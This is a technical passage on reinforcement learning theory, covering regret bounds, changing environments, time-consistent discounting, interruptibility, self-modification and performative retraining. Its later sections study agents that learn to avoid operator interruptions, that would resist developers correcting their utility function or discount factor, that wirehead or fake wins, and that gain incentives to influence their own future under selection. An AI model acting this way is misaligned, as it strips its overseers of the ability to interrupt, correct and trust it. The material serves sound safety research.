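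Jaksch and colleagues measure the difficulty of an MDP by its diameter D, which is the longest average travel time from any state to any other when the agent uses the policy that is fastest on average for that pair. The diameter is finite exactly when the MDP is communicating, and it limits how much reward the agent can lose through a wrong action.

The UCRL2 algorithm is given the states and actions but not the rewards or transitions. It divides its run into episodes and uses one policy throughout each.

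1. At the start of an episode, it estimates every reward and transition probability from its counts so far.
2. It forms the set of all MDPs that are statistically plausible given those counts. The margins around an estimate shrink roughly with the square root of the number of times the agent has tried that action in that state.
3. It finds the plausible MDP with the highest achievable average reward, along with a policy that comes close to achieving it.
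4. It follows this policy until, in some state, it has used the chosen action as often within the episode as in all earlier episodes together. Then a new episode begins.

The optimism in step 3 makes the agent explore. If the chosen policy is as good as hoped, the agent loses nothing, and if it is not, the agent collects data that correct the estimate. Step 4 prevents the constant crossing in Ortner's example. If the agent has used an action 100 times, it must use it another 100 times before that action can end an episode. With S states and A actions, there are at most SA·log₂(8T/SA) episodes in T steps. For the two rooms, the limit is 83 episodes in the first million steps.

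Jaksch and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the regret after T steps is at most

34·D·S·√(A·T·log(T/δ))

In the proof, each new episode adds at most D to the regret, so the total regret from policy changes grows only with log T. Errors in the estimated transitions contribute most of the √T term, so they add far more regret than policy changes when the agent switches this rarely.

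No algorithm can avoid √T growth in every MDP. For any learner and any large enough S, A, D and T, some MDP gives it an expected regret of at least 0.015·√(DSAT). UCRL2's upper bound is larger than this by a factor of √(DS), ignoring constants and the logarithm. In a particular MDP where the best long-run average reward exceeds the next best by g, UCRL2's expected regret grows only with log T, but the bound includes a constant that depends on how long each policy takes to come within g/2 of its long-run average.

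These results describe how loss grows over long runs more than they predict how much a deployed controller will lose. For the two rooms, with D = 1 and δ = 0.05, the upper bound falls below 1 per step only after about 137,000 steps, which is more than a year at five minutes per step. An agent can't lose more than 1 per step anyway, so the bound is uninformative until then. A person would solve the same problem in three or four steps. The algorithm may do much better than its guarantee.

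The benchmark also assumes that the learner can represent the best policy. For the agent that could not tell states A and B apart, the best fixed policy available averages 0.5 per step, while alternating between actions earns 1. An agent that alternates therefore has a regret of −T/2 over T steps against the best fixed policy it can represent, and regret this negative suggests that a fixed policy is too weak a standard.

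### Changing rewards

Even-Dar and colleagues consider a world whose transitions are fixed and known but whose reward function may change at every step. One of their examples is a shop manager who knows the pattern of demand while prices and storage costs keep changing. After each step, the manager learns what every action would have earned in every state, but knows nothing about future rewards. The aim is to do nearly as well as the best fixed policy in hindsight.

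Even-Dar and colleagues run a separate expert algorithm in each state, which gradually shifts weight to the actions that have done well. They score each action by its differential value under the current policy and the latest reward function, so the score includes the action's delayed effects. With 20 states and three actions, each algorithm chooses among three actions, while a single algorithm that treated every deterministic policy as an expert would have to choose among about 3.5 billion, which is impractical.

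The expert algorithms must also change their choices slowly. Even-Dar and colleagues require that the action probabilities at step t change by at most √(log A / t). With three actions, this is about 0.01 at step 10,000 and 0.001 at step 1,000,000. The analysis then compares the learner with any fixed policy in three parts:

- The fixed policy's actual reward differs from its long-run average by at most about 2τ in total.
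- Measured by long-run averages alone, the expert algorithms fall behind the fixed policy by an amount that grows with √T.
- The learner's actual reward differs from the long-run averages of its successive policies because its state distribution lags behind. The lag at step t is at most about τ²√(log A / t), and these lags also add up to an amount proportional to √T.

The total regret therefore grows with √T. It also depends on the mixing time and the logarithm of the number of actions, but not on the number of states. *Online learning with dynamics* (2020) reaches the same rate with a more general argument, and Jaksch and colleagues describe this rate as the best possible.

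The assumption that every policy mixes within the same τ is strong. Even-Dar and colleagues suggest that if τ is unreasonably large, one could choose a horizon and compete only with policies that mix within it. This makes the problem manageable but excludes slower policies from the comparison, even if one of them is the best. The rewards also must not depend on the agent's past actions. Jaksch and colleagues cite a result that an opponent who chooses rewards in response to the learner's history can cause regret proportional to T.

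Transition probabilities can also change. *Online Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Adversarially Chosen Transition Probability Distributions* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and Szepesvári, 2013) proves √T regret against every policy in a chosen set, again under a uniform mixing condition. Its method is efficient only if the set is fairly small, and the paper leaves the general case open.

### Dynamic regret and a budget of change

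A learner can have no regret against the best fixed policy and still perform badly. Suppose one action earns 1 in summer and 0 in winter, another does the reverse, and the state does not include the season. Every fixed policy averages 0.5 over the year, so a learner that earns 0.5 has no regret, even though one that adapted to the seasons would earn close to 1.

Dynamic regret compares the learner with a sequence of policies that may change at every step, whereas static regret compares it with a single fixed policy. *Dynamic Regret of Online Markov Decision Processes* (2022) studies dynamic regret in endless tasks with uniform mixing and reduces it to an expert problem that penalises the learner for switching. The same penalty appears in the two-room example, because a new policy takes time to reach its long-run average reward.

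No learner can match every sequence. If a fair coin decides at each step which of two actions earns 1, the best sequence in hindsight earns T, and any learner expects T/2. A useful bound must therefore limit how much the world changes. Jaksch and colleagues allow the MDP to change at most ℓ − 1 times in T steps, with a diameter of at most D throughout, and compare the learner with the best policy for each period. They restart UCRL2 from nothing at steps i³/ℓ², rounded up, for i = 1, 2, 3 and so on. With ℓ = 10, this makes 464 restarts in a million steps, and the last of them are about 6,500 steps apart. With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret is at most

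65·ℓ^(1/3)·T^(2/3)·D·S·√(A·log(T/δ))

The power 2/3 comes from balancing two losses. With rare restarts, the agent may rely on outdated data long after a change, while with frequent restarts it repeatedly relearns a world that has not changed. The chosen schedule makes both losses grow at the same rate, but the designer must know ℓ to set it. The constants are again so large that, for the two rooms with ℓ = 10 and δ = 0.05, the bound falls below 1 per step only after about 8 billion steps.

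*Markov Decision Processes with Arbitrary Reward Processes* (2009) includes a method that tracks the best policy as long as that policy changes infrequently. A budget can also limit the size of the changes instead of their number. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues point out that one bound of this kind, which grows with the total variation in the transitions, can become proportional to T.

When the world changes at a steady rate, ℓ is proportional to T. Then ℓ^(1/3)·T^(2/3) is also proportional to T, and the bound no longer shows that regret per step approaches zero. Kumar and colleagues give an example in which no agent can make it do so. An agent repeatedly chooses which of two coins to toss and earns 1 for heads. At each step, each coin may be replaced by a new one with an unknown bias. The agent can never finish learning, so it always earns less on average than an agent that knows the current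 biases.

The same example partly answers the earlier objection that average reward ignores a slow start. Because the coins keep changing, a slow learner loses reward after every replacement, which lowers its long-run average.

Dynamic regret is also useful for agents that change their behaviour without changing their weights. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) surveys agents that adapt using the record of recent events in their input. It recommends reporting dynamic regret together with how quickly an agent recovers after a change, because a good overall average can hide a long period of acting on outdated information.

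### Mixing times in larger tasks

These guarantees all weaken as the mixing time or the diameter grows, and Riemer and colleagues argue that both grow with the size of the problems continual learning is meant for. They model a large environment as regions, such as separate tasks, connected by narrow passages. The agent stays in each region for a long time, so its long-run share of time in each becomes clear only after it has moved between them repeatedly. They prove that when such an environment grows in proportion, with its regions keeping an interior as well as a boundary, the mixing time of the best policy grows at least as fast as some positive power of the number of states.

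In the simplest case, the agent follows a fixed schedule and spends m steps on each of n tasks. Getting from a state in one task to a state in another can then take on the order of m × n steps, whatever the agent does. Riemer and colleagues tested how closely mixing times, the number of steps before the average reward comes close to its long-run value, follow this figure. They ran already trained policies while switching at random among up to seven Atari games. For an error of 10%, the mixing time grew roughly linearly with the number of games, from two to six, and with the time per game, from 1,000 to 30,000 steps. It was shorter than m × n only when they accepted errors of more than 30%. They found a similar result for the time per task with simulated robots.

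A common benchmark trains agents on six Atari games for 50 million steps each. Riemer and colleagues extrapolate that its mixing time would be about 5 billion steps for a 10% error and 15 billion for a 5% error, the latter being 50 times as long as one pass through all six games. The extrapolation assumes that mixing time keeps growing linearly with task length, up to lengths more than 1,000 times greater than any they measured. They also used fixed policies and set the task schedule from outside, so the experiment measures how slow the task sequence is, not the effect of learning.

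They also trained agents in a simulated three-dimensional grid with up to 1,000 goals. An agent with a single goal learned it almost perfectly in 10,000 steps. With many goals and long periods on each, agents did little better than chance. Riemer and colleagues attribute this to updates that favour the current task over the long-run mix of tasks. This explanation is plausible, but in the most extreme setting each goal lasted 10,000 steps, the length of the whole training run. Those agents saw only one goal, so their poor average over the others is also due to never having trained on them.

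An agent can calculate the long-run distribution instead of waiting for it to appear. In small tabular tasks, Riemer and colleagues had agents learn a model of the environment and solve for the long-run distribution of the current policy. As the tasks grew, these agents had consistently lower lifetime regret than standard methods. The calculation inverts a matrix with a row for every state, so it can't be applied directly to large environments. It also gives the distribution that the current policy would have if the agent never changed it again.

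## What the agent assumes about its own future policy

The discounted value v_π(s) is the expected return if the agent follows π forever, which it won't do if an update is going to change its policy. Suppose a cooling agent can chill a building tonight, which lowers tonight's reward by 1 and raises tomorrow's by 3 if the agent then runs the fans slowly. Its present policy would run them slowly, so chilling has the higher value under that policy. But if tomorrow's policy runs the fans at full speed regardless, the agent loses 1 tonight and gains nothing tomorrow.

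An agent therefore needs some assumption about how it will choose its later actions. It may assume that it will carry out the plan that now looks best, always take the action with the highest estimated value, or keep behaving as it does now. It may also assume that its current action could change its policy or even its goal.

### Plans that an agent later abandons

An agent can abandon a plan even if nobody updates the agent and it knows its environment perfectly. This happens when the relative weights of two future rewards change as the rewards come closer. Suppose the weight of a reward is 1/(1 + delay), a form of hyperbolic discounting, and the agent can choose a reward of 1 at step 3 or 1.6 at step 5. At step 0 it prefers the later reward (0.27 against 0.25), but at step 3 it prefers the earlier one (1 against 0.53).

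| Judged at | 1 at step 3 | 1.6 at step 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Step 0 | 1/4 = 0.25 | 1.6/6 ≈ 0.27 |
| Step 1 | 1/3 ≈ 0.33 | 1.6/5 = 0.32 |
| Step 3 | 1 | 1.6/3 ≈ 0.53 |

At step 0 the agent plans to wait for the larger reward, 1.6 at step 5. At step 1 it prefers the smaller reward, 1 at step 3, and at step 3 it takes that reward, although it has learned nothing new. With a constant discount factor γ, the agent would compare γ³ with 1.6γ⁵ at step 0, and 1 with 1.6γ² at step 3. Both comparisons favor waiting if γ is above about 0.79 and the smaller reward if γ is below that, so the agent's preference would never change.

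Time consistency is the property that a plan judged best now is still judged best when the time comes to carry it out. The economist Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that, among weights that depend only on delay, only those of a constant discount factor have this property. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, extend his result to weights that may also depend on the agent's age. Write d_k(t) for the weight that the agent at step k gives to a reward at step t. The weights are time-consistent in every environment exactly when those at each step k are a positive multiple of the original ones:

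d_k(t) = α_k d₁(t) for all t ≥ k

1. If the weights are proportional in this way, the value of every plan at step k is α_k times its value under the original weights, so the plans keep their order.
2. If they are not proportional, the relative weight of some two dates differs between step 1 and step k. One can then choose a reward for each date so that the agent prefers the first at step 1 and the second at step k.
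3. Suppose the weight depends only on the delay. A reward that is n + 1 steps away at step 1 is n steps away at step 2, so proportional weights require every extra step of delay to multiply the weight by the same factor. That factor is γ, which gives Strotz's result.

Weights that depend on the date allow more freedom. An agent is consistent if it counts all rewards equally until a fixed end date, or if it gives a reward at step t the weight 1/t². *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation* (Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues, 2017) describes the second kind of weighting, called power discounting. At step 100, an agent using 1/t² gives a reward 100 steps later a quarter of the weight of an immediate one. At step 10,000, it gives a reward 100 steps later 98% of the weight of an immediate one. The agent grows more patient with age but does not go back on its plans,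 because the relative weight of any two dates never changes.

Average reward is consistent too, since steps that have already passed don't affect the long-run average. Changing γ during deployment, which Naik and colleagues suggest an agent could do, can make its plans inconsistent. In the example above, an agent with γ = 0.7 plans to take the 1 at step 3, because 1.6 × 0.49 is 0.78. If its γ has risen to 0.9 by then, it waits for the 1.6. Lattimore and Hutter prove that small changes do little harm when rewards are between 0 and 1, because the agent's loss, judged by its original weights, has an upper bound that grows with the total change in its weights. Rounding errors in γ are therefore harmless, but a deliberate switch from 0.7 to 0.9 may not be.

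### Naive and sophisticated planners

At every step, a naive planner chooses the best plan under its current weights and assumes that it will follow that plan. A sophisticated planner predicts what it will actually choose later and plans around that. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives an example in which the two act differently. A person can buy a gym membership (a reward of −1), then exercise (−16), then enjoy the benefits (+30), or can go home at either of the first two steps for a reward of 0. Rewards are again weighted by 1/(1 + delay).

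Before the purchase, the plan to buy the membership and exercise is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it beats going home. After the purchase, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better. The naive planner buys the membership, never exercises and ends up with −1. The sophisticated planner foresees this and does not buy. It would pay any immediate fee below 1 for a contract that forced it to exercise. Skalse and Abate conclude that such an agent has no unambiguous best policy, because the answer depends on whether its judgement before or after buying counts.

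Naive planning can be much worse than this. In an example from Lattimore and Hutter, the agent can collect a single reward of t/(t + 1) at a step t of its choice, and it considers only the present step and the next one. At step 1, it can have 1/2 now or 2/3 at the next step, so it waits. At step 2, it can have 2/3 now or 3/4 at the next step, so it waits again. At every step it plans to collect the reward at the next one and then breaks that plan, so it waits forever and earns 0. An agent with γ = 0.9 collects 3/4 at step 3. The preparation task in an earlier section led to the same endless delay under average reward, but that task had no best stopping time.

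Planning a fixed number of steps ahead is common, for example in game-playing programs. Lattimore and Hutter note that serious failures of this kind seem rare in practice, presumably because few games keep offering something slightly better on the next move.

Lattimore and Hutter propose that an agent that knows it is inconsistent treat its choice at each step as the move of a separate player with that step's weights. The agent then looks for a policy from which no single player would gain by deviating. They prove that at least one such policy exists, provided that rewards in the very distant future count for almost nothing. The waiting task has exactly two, because it is best to wait if the next player will collect and to collect if the next player will wait. The first collects at odd steps and earns 1/2, the second collects at even steps and earns 2/3, and both improve on 0.

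This solution requires the agent to know its weights at every future step. If several policies qualify, the agent must follow the same one in its later choices. Both requirements are hard to meet when developers decide on updates as they go.

A naive agent may be able to become sophisticated by learning from its own past behavior. *From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems* (2024) studies tasks in which an agent decides when to stop. If a naive agent observes what it actually does and takes this into account in its next plan, its strategy matches the sophisticated one after several rounds. This takes longer when the agent distorts probabilities more. It also requires the agent's past choices to be a good guide to its later ones, which they may not be after its policy changes.

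Lamont and colleagues tested a planner that knew its environment and could take a reward of 4 at any step or hold out for six steps and receive 1,000. They counted an action as inconsistent if it differed from the plan of one step earlier. They found no inconsistent actions with constant discount factors from 0.1 to 1.0. With one hyperbolic setting, the planner took the 4 at every step, each time planning to start holding out at the next one. It earned 792 in 200 steps, compared with 33,000 for an agent that held out. This is a clear case of naive planning, but the settings at which it occurred are less reliable, because the paper reports more patience at larger values of a parameter that should reduce patience according to the paper's own formula.

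### Greedy action or present behaviour

A constant discount factor removes one reason for abandoning a plan, but a learning agent has others. It sometimes explores by trying actions it rates as worse, and its ratings change as it learns. Two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, handle these later actions differently. Q-learning moves its estimate Q(s, a) towards the target r + γ max Q(s′, ·). Sarsa uses the target r + γ Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually takes in the next state s′.

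Q-learning values an action as if the agent will always take its highest-rated action from then on, whereas Sarsa values it as if the agent will keep following its current policy, including exploration.

The usual example is a robot walking beside a cliff. Suppose the short route takes 12 steps, 10 of them along the edge, and a safe detour takes 16. Each step costs 1 and a fall costs 100, after which the robot resumes from where it was before the fall. On 10% of steps the robot moves in one of four directions at random, so each step along the edge carries a 2.5% risk of a fall. If we ignore the other effects of random moves, the expected costs are as follows.

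| | Short route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy from now on | 12 | 16 |
| Exploring on 10% of steps | 12 + 10 × 0.025 × 100 = 37 | 16 |

Q-learning estimates the first row and takes the short route, while Sarsa estimates the second row and takes the detour. Q-learning loses 37 per trip on the short route for as long as it explores.

Which assumption is better depends on what happens after training. If the developers freeze the policy at release and turn exploration off, the short route does have a total penalty of 12, and an agent trained with Sarsa takes four unnecessary steps on every trip. If the robot keeps learning in use, Sarsa's forecast is accurate, and the robot would switch to the short route only if exploration fell below 1.6% of steps.

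The two methods agree in the limit if exploration fades to zero slowly enough that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. Orseau and Armstrong (2016) explain in *Safely Interruptible Agents* that both then converge to the optimal policy in a finite communicating MDP. An agent that must keep exploring because its world keeps changing never reaches this limit.

Neither target accounts for future learning. Q-learning takes its maximum over current estimates, and Sarsa draws the action a′ from the current policy. Suppose the robot will receive better balance software next week that makes the edge safe. Sarsa will keep avoiding the edge until experience shows that the risk has gone, and it gathers little of that experience while it takes the detour.

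### What interruptions teach an agent

The same difference affects how an agent responds to people who interrupt it. In Orseau and Armstrong's example, a warehouse robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it rains on the robot, a person has to shut it down and bring it in. This lowers the expected reward for trying to carry a box from 1 to 0.5, so the robot has a reason to stay indoors. But its owner wants it to carry boxes whenever nobody intervenes.

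Orseau and Armstrong propose that an interruption should temporarily replace the agent's policy instead of changing what its actions lead to. They call an agent safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, the policy it learns approaches the one that would be best if nobody interrupted it again.

A small MDP with γ = 0.5 shows why Sarsa fails this test. In state 1, action b gives a reward of 0.9 and keeps the agent there, while action a gives 1 and leads to state 2. In state 2, action a also gives 1, but operators may force the agent to take b, which gives 0.

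1. Without interruptions, always taking a is worth 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2. Taking b once in state 1 and then always a is worth 0.9 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.9. The agent should therefore enter state 2.
2. If operators interrupt at least half the time, entering state 2 is worth at most 1 + 0.25 + 0.5 = 1.75.
3. Staying in state 1 forever is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.5) = 1.8, and nobody interrupts the agent there.

Sarsa learns from the actions that operators force on the agent, so it arrives at the values in steps 2 and 3, and the agent in effect learns to avoid interruption by staying in state 1. Q-learning uses the value of the best action in state 2, whatever the operators made the agent do, so it keeps the values in step 1 and the agent continues to enter state 2.

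Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible in any finite communicating MDP, given suitable step sizes and enough exploration, and that Sarsa in general is not. A small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible. After an interruption, the update uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the one the operators forced. They also construct an agent that is safely interruptible in all deterministic environments that a computer could simulate, though no real computer could run this agent.

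Q-learning passes the test because it acts, wrongly, as though interruptions will never happen again. It loses reward whenever they do, but that loss is reasonable for an owner who wants to keep control of the agent. However, Orseau and Armstrong point out that an agent that knows it will be interrupted at 2 a.m. every night should prepare, for example by finishing delicate work first, and that this may need a completely different solution. Planned policy updates raise the same problem, because an agent that ignores them will leave tasks half done.

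The proof also requires that interruptions sometimes fail, because an agent that operators always stopped at the same place could never explore beyond it. One schedule that satisfies the proof has interruptions fail with probability c/ln t at step t, for a constant c of at most 1. With c = 1, the stop button would still have no effect 7% of the time after a million steps. A smaller c makes the button more reliable but slows exploration in the places where operators intervene. The result also holds only if interruptions work by changing the agent's actions. If a person carries the robot indoors and the robot records this as an outcome of going outside, Q-learning too will learn to stay inside. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether policy-search methods, which adjust the policy directly, can be made safely interruptible as easily.

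### Actions that change the agent itself

An interruption changes the agent's policy from outside. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) consider an agent that can change itself. Each action in their model has two parts: an ordinary action in the world and a choice of the policy or utility function that the agent will use from the next step on. A utility function gives each history a score from 0 to 1, and the agent maximises the discounted sum of these scores.

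Their chess example shows the danger. An agent plays by typing moves into a text interface and receives a reward for winning. It discovers a bug that lets it type a command to replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Whether the agent uses the bug depends on how it evaluates the future. Everitt and colleagues distinguish three value functions:

- A hedonistic value function scores later steps with whichever utility function the agent will have by then.
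- An ignorant value function uses the current utility function and assumes that the current policy will choose all later actions.
- A realistic value function uses the current utility function but takes account of the policy that will actually be in control.

Suppose a cooling controller with γ = 0.9 scores 0.8 per step under its current utility function. It can replace that function with one that always gives 1. The change would take effect from the next step, after which the controller would leave the fans off and score 0.2 per step under the original function.

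| Value function | Keep the utility function | Replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 8 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 8 | 8 |
| Realistic | 8 | 0.8 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.6 |

Everitt and colleagues prove a general result for each row. For a hedonistic agent, installing a utility function that always gives 1 is optimal, since nothing can score higher. An ignorant agent is indifferent between modifications, so it may damage itself by accident. The ordinary value function v_π also fails to account for the effects of self-modification.

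The theorem about realistic agents is that if the first policy is optimal by the original utility function, every later policy the agent adopts is also optimal by that function in the situations that actually arise. The proof works forward one step at a time.

1. Suppose the agent is considering a new policy that would act worse than the best available after some observation.
2. The agent gives every possible observation a probability above zero, so this flaw lowers the expected value of adopting the policy.
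3. Adopting it is then not optimal, so the agent adopts only policies that act optimally after whatever it observes next.
4. The new policy is again optimal by the original standard, so the same argument applies at the next step.

The agent may still make harmless changes, such as rewriting its code to run faster. The theorem is stronger than an earlier result in Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), which assumed that an agent modifies itself only if this strictly increases its expected value. Everitt and colleagues let the agent break ties in any way, so their theorem covers every optimal policy.

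The theorem rests on four assumptions. The first policy must maximise the realistic value exactly, so the theorem does not cover an agent with rough estimates. The agent must know what each modification would do, which Everitt and colleagues name as the next assumption to relax. It must regard every observation as possible. The environment's responses and the utility function must not depend on the modifications. This last condition fails if engineers read the agent's code and react to what they find. The theorem also does not rule out the chess agent tampering with the chess program so that it reports false wins, because this does not change the utility function.

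This protection makes the agent harder for developers to correct. A realistic agent judges every update by its present goal, and Hibbard's result covers the agent's discounting as well as its utility function. In the two-choice task, an agent with γ = 0.8 prefers to go left. An update to γ = 0.9 would make it go right, so by its present standard it should refuse the update, even if the developers chose 0.8 by mistake. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their realistic agents would resist corrections to a badly specified utility function. Such agents may also switch off their own exploration, since exploring usually lowers expected reward, and so stop learning what their designers value.

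These results do not apply directly to ordinary learning. Everitt and colleagues point out that Q-learning and Sarsa do not modify their policies in this sense, because each follows a single history-dependent policy throughout. The model also leaves out updates made by others, so it describes what an agent would choose for itself but not how it would act if it expected an update it could not prevent.

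### Long-run behaviour without a long-run objective

An agent with γ = 0 gives no weight to future rewards, so it should have no interest in its future policy. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows that setting γ = 0 can still fail to prevent an agent from investing in later gains when another process selects among learners.

Their main test is a prisoner's dilemma that the agent plays against its own previous action, which it cannot observe.

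| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected at the last step | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated at the last step | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more than cooperating at the present step and lowers the next step's reward by 1. An agent with γ = 0 should defect every time, which earns an average reward of −0.5, while constant cooperation averages 0. Cooperation has the higher discounted value only if γ is above 0.5. Krueger and colleagues treat defection as the intended behaviour and fail an agent that mostly cooperates, because the designer in their test wants an agent that does not sacrifice present reward to influence its future.

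A standard policy gradient method with γ = 0 adjusts each learner's single parameter, which sets its probability of defecting. An outer loop, called population-based training, scores each learner after every interval of T steps by its reward on the last step. It then replaces the lowest-scoring 20% of learners with copies of the highest-scoring 20% and randomly changes the learning rates.

The learners almost always defected without the outer loop. Large populations trained with it often learned to cooperate, and shorter intervals strengthened the effect. A prediction task gave similar results. The learner had to predict two random numbers, both 0 on average, but predicting above 0.5 for one made the other easier to predict at the next step. Ordinary training kept the predictions accurate, while populations under selection often gave up accuracy now to make later predictions easier.

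Krueger and colleagues suggest two explanations. The outer loop may evaluate learners over more than one step, so it favors those whose earlier cooperation has raised their reward by the end of the interval. This cannot explain why cooperation also appeared with T = 1. In that case, the cause seems to be a correlation between a learner's successive actions. A learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated at the previous step, so it tends to earn 0, while an established defector earns −0.5. A learner that starts to defect earns 0.5 once, but scores below the cooperators from its second defection on.

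They tested the two explanations separately. When they replaced population-based training with an outer loop that maximised total reward over the interval, cooperation appeared only for T above 1, as the first explanation predicts. To test the second, they used Q-learning with γ = 0, 10% exploration and no outer loop. This agent takes its preferred action on 95% of steps. Defecting therefore earns about −0.45 on average in periods when the agent mostly defects, and cooperating earns about −0.05 in periods when it mostly cooperates. An agent that averages over all its experience can wrongly attribute this difference between periods to its choice of action on each step.

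The Q-learning agent cooperated most of the time in 10 of 30 runs, and this continued in longer runs of 50,000 steps. But it did so only when the experimenters gave it an artificial first memory of a bad result from defecting and started it as if it had just cooperated. From an ordinary start, it always learned to defect. The evidence for an effect without an outer loop is therefore much weaker than the evidence for selection.

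Krueger and colleagues also tried a countermeasure called context swapping, which moves the learners between copies of the environment as they train. A learner's cooperation then improves the next reward of whichever learner takes its place, so selection no longer favours cooperation. Swapping reduced cooperation almost to the level without an outer loop, except with 10 learners and T = 1, when they still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Swapping did not work in a simulated news service, where selection also sped up changes in users' interests. The copies of that environment became different from one another, so a learner moved to another copy faced a different task.

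These experiments show that γ = 0 in the learning algorithm does not guarantee short-sighted behaviour, but they give little evidence of how often the problem occurs in practice. The tests deliberately include an obvious incentive, and the learners in the main test are simple enough to find it easily. Population-based training also copies the learners' parameters directly, which gives it more influence than most outer loops have. Developers also select among learners when they retrain several versions of a model and release the one with the best results last month. However, they usually have far fewer candidates and select at much longer intervals, and both differences weakened the effect in the tests.

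## Policies retrained on the data they generate

A deployed policy helps produce the records that developers later use to retrain it, yet developers usually assume that those records show how the world will behave after the update. Suppose a bank's model rates an applicant as risky, so the bank charges a higher interest rate. The higher interest makes a default more likely, and the next round of data seems to confirm the rating. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) uses this example and calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts.

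They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters θ, and they define two standards for a model:

- It is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that this model produces.
- It is performatively optimal if no other model would do better on the data that the other model would itself produce.

In one of their examples, each borrower has a feature X that is +1 or −1. The model predicts a default with probability 0.5 + θX, and the true probability is 0.5 + 0.2X + 0.2θX, where the last term is the effect of the prediction. Retraining on the latest data replaces θ with 0.2 + 0.2θ. Starting from θ = 0, repeated retraining gives 0.2, 0.24, 0.248 and so on, approaching 0.25. At that stable point, the model predicts a 75% probability of default for borrowers with X = +1, which matches the true probability.

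The optimal model has θ = 1/3. It predicts that 83% of the same group will default when the true figure is 77%, yet its average squared error is lower than the stable model's (0.183 against 0.188). More extreme predictions push the two groups' default rates further apart, which makes outcomes easier to predict. The optimal model is chosen to take advantage of this influence on borrowers, which is left out of account in choosing the stable model, and neither standard measures whether the influence is good for borrowers.

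### Stable and optimal policies

*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) extends these ideas to policies. Deploying a policy π produces an MDP M(π), whose rewards and transition probabilities may depend on π. Let V(π′; π) be the discounted value of following π′ in M(π). A policy π is stable if V(π; π) is at least V(π′; π) for every π′, and optimal if V(π; π) is at least V(π′; π′) for every π′.

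For example, a navigation app might send a share p of drivers down a side road (action a) and the rest along a main road (action b). The side road grows more congested as p rises, so its reward per driver is 1 − p, while the main road's is always 0.4. The average reward is therefore p(1 − p) + 0.4(1 − p).

| p | Side road pays | Main road pays | Average reward | Choice after full retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
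| 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 + 0.40 = 0.40 | p = 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.21 + 0.28 = 0.49 | p = 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.24 + 0.16 = 0.40 | no reason to change |
| 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | p = 0 |

Full retraining treats the latest rewards as fixed and chooses the best policy for them. When everyone is on the main road, the side road appears to give a reward of 1, so the app sends everyone there and gets 0. It then sends everyone back to the main road and gets 0.4. The policy alternates forever between p = 1 and p = 0, and its average reward is 0.2.

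The only stable policy is p = 0.6, where both roads give the same reward. Its average reward is 0.40, the same as if the app never used the side road. The optimum is p = 0.3, which averages 0.49 but is not stable. If the developers deployed it, their data would show a reward of 0.7 for the side road and 0.4 for the other road, and the next full retraining would replace it with a worse policy.

A stable policy can also use an action too little. In an example from Mandal and colleagues, a policy chooses action a with probability p and action b otherwise. Action a gives a reward of ½ − εp and action b gives ½ + εp, where ε is a small positive number. Always choosing b is stable and gives an expected reward of ½. Setting p = ¼ increases the expected reward to ½ + ε/8, because occasionally using the worse action raises the reward for the better one.

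### When repeated retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues give a condition under which repeated retraining converges. It involves three quantities:

- ε is the sensitivity of the data. It limits how far the distribution can move for each unit of change in the model's parameters.
- β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the parameters or the data change.
- c is the least curvature of the loss as a function of the parameters. (Perdomo and colleagues call it γ, but it has no connection with the discount factor.)

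If the developers retrain two different models, the distance between their parameters becomes at most εβ/c times what it was. When ε is below c/β, this factor is less than 1, so every starting model approaches the same stable point. In the loan example, the stable point is 0.25, and each round of retraining divides the distance to it by five. The theorem covers full retraining with unlimited data, and a similar result holds for single gradient steps.

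Perdomo and colleagues also prove that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the assumptions is violated. The navigation app lacks the required curvature because, with the roads' rewards held fixed, its average reward is linear in p, so the best choice is almost always 0 or 1. Even if the side road's reward were 0.4 + 0.1(0.6 − p), which responds to traffic only a tenth as strongly, full retraining would still flip p between 0 and 1.

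Mandal and colleagues add curvature by subtracting a penalty from the objective. The penalty is λ/2 times the sum of the squared discounted visits to each state and action, so it favours policies that spread their visits. They prove that retraining converges if

λ > 12·S^(3/2)·(2ε_r + 5S·ε_p)/(1−γ)⁴

where S is the number of states, and ε_r and ε_p measure how strongly rewards and transitions respond to a change in visits. For given sensitivities, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the required penalty by 10,000.

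For the navigation app with γ = 0, the penalty changes the retraining rule to

new p = 0.5 + (0.6 − p)/(2λ), cut off at 0 and 1

With λ = 0.4, the policy still flips between 1 and 0. With λ = 1, it goes from 1 to 0.3, then 0.65, then 0.475, and settles at about 0.533. The policy converges for any λ above 0.5, but the theorem guarantees this only for λ above about 17, where the policy settles at 0.503. With a penalty that strong, the app chooses roads with nearly equal probability, so guaranteeing convergence can remove most of the influence that rewards have on the policy.

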